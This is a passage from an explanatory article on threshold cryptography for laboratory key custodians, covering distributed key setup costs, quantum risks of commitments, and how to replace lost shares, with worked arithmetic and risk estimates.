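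Le Mouël and colleagues timed both setups in Python, with all parties on one machine. With four parties, TDiSE's setup was about 1.2 times slower than DiSE's. With 24, it was 7 to 10 times slower, because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of parties, but it still took less than a second. These timings exclude network delays, which a laboratory that generates a key once every few years can easily tolerate.

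A more serious drawback is that everyone must restart the setup if one check fails. Since the protocol does not identify who cheated, a single custodian can block setup indefinitely. Le Mouël and colleagues accept this because a party that the others excluded would have no assurance that the secret was random. In exchange, the setup needs less computation. Inside one laboratory, an administrator can investigate the five servers, but organisations that distrust one another would do better with a protocol that identifies the cheater, such as Sharma and Srivastava's.

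Custodians who want a shared AES key can choose random strings in the same way, but Brandão and Peralta warn that committing to an AES-256 key on an elliptic curve makes the whole scheme vulnerable to quantum computers. If the custodians publish g raised to the key, a quantum computer can work out the key. A Pedersen commitment would still hide the key, but a custodian with a quantum computer could open the commitment to a false share. Hash-based commitments avoid both problems, but the custodians cannot add them together when they refresh their shares.

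### How many shares can disappear

In a three-of-five threshold scheme, the key cannot be recovered once three shares are lost. If that key wraps every data key in the archive, the whole archive becomes unreadable.

The remaining custodians can replace a lost share as long as at least three are left. If custodian 5 loses the refreshed share, custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recompute it as 3·10 − 8·14 + 6·6 = −46, which is 5 modulo 17. They should not send custodian 5 the three terms unmasked, because custodian 5 could divide each term by its public weight and learn their shares. They can first add random numbers that sum to zero to the terms, or run the transfer protocol again.

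Replacing lost shares promptly protects against losing the key more than adding a few extra shares does. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance of losing a share in any year. If nobody replaces lost shares for ten years, the risk of losing the key is about 4.6% when recovery needs three of five shares and 2.4% when it needs four of seven. If the laboratory uses the three-of-five scheme, checks all the shares every year and replaces any that are missing, the risk over the decade is about 0.08%.

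Anyone choosing a threshold product should therefore ask how it replaces shares. Brandão and Peralta require that submissions to NIST's call discuss recovery from leaked shares or compromised parties, but not that they implement it. The laboratory should also rehearse the procedure on a test key, because a refresh that fails halfway can destroy shares. No one should erase the old shares until every custodian has safely stored its new one and the group has used the new shares to unwrap a real data key.
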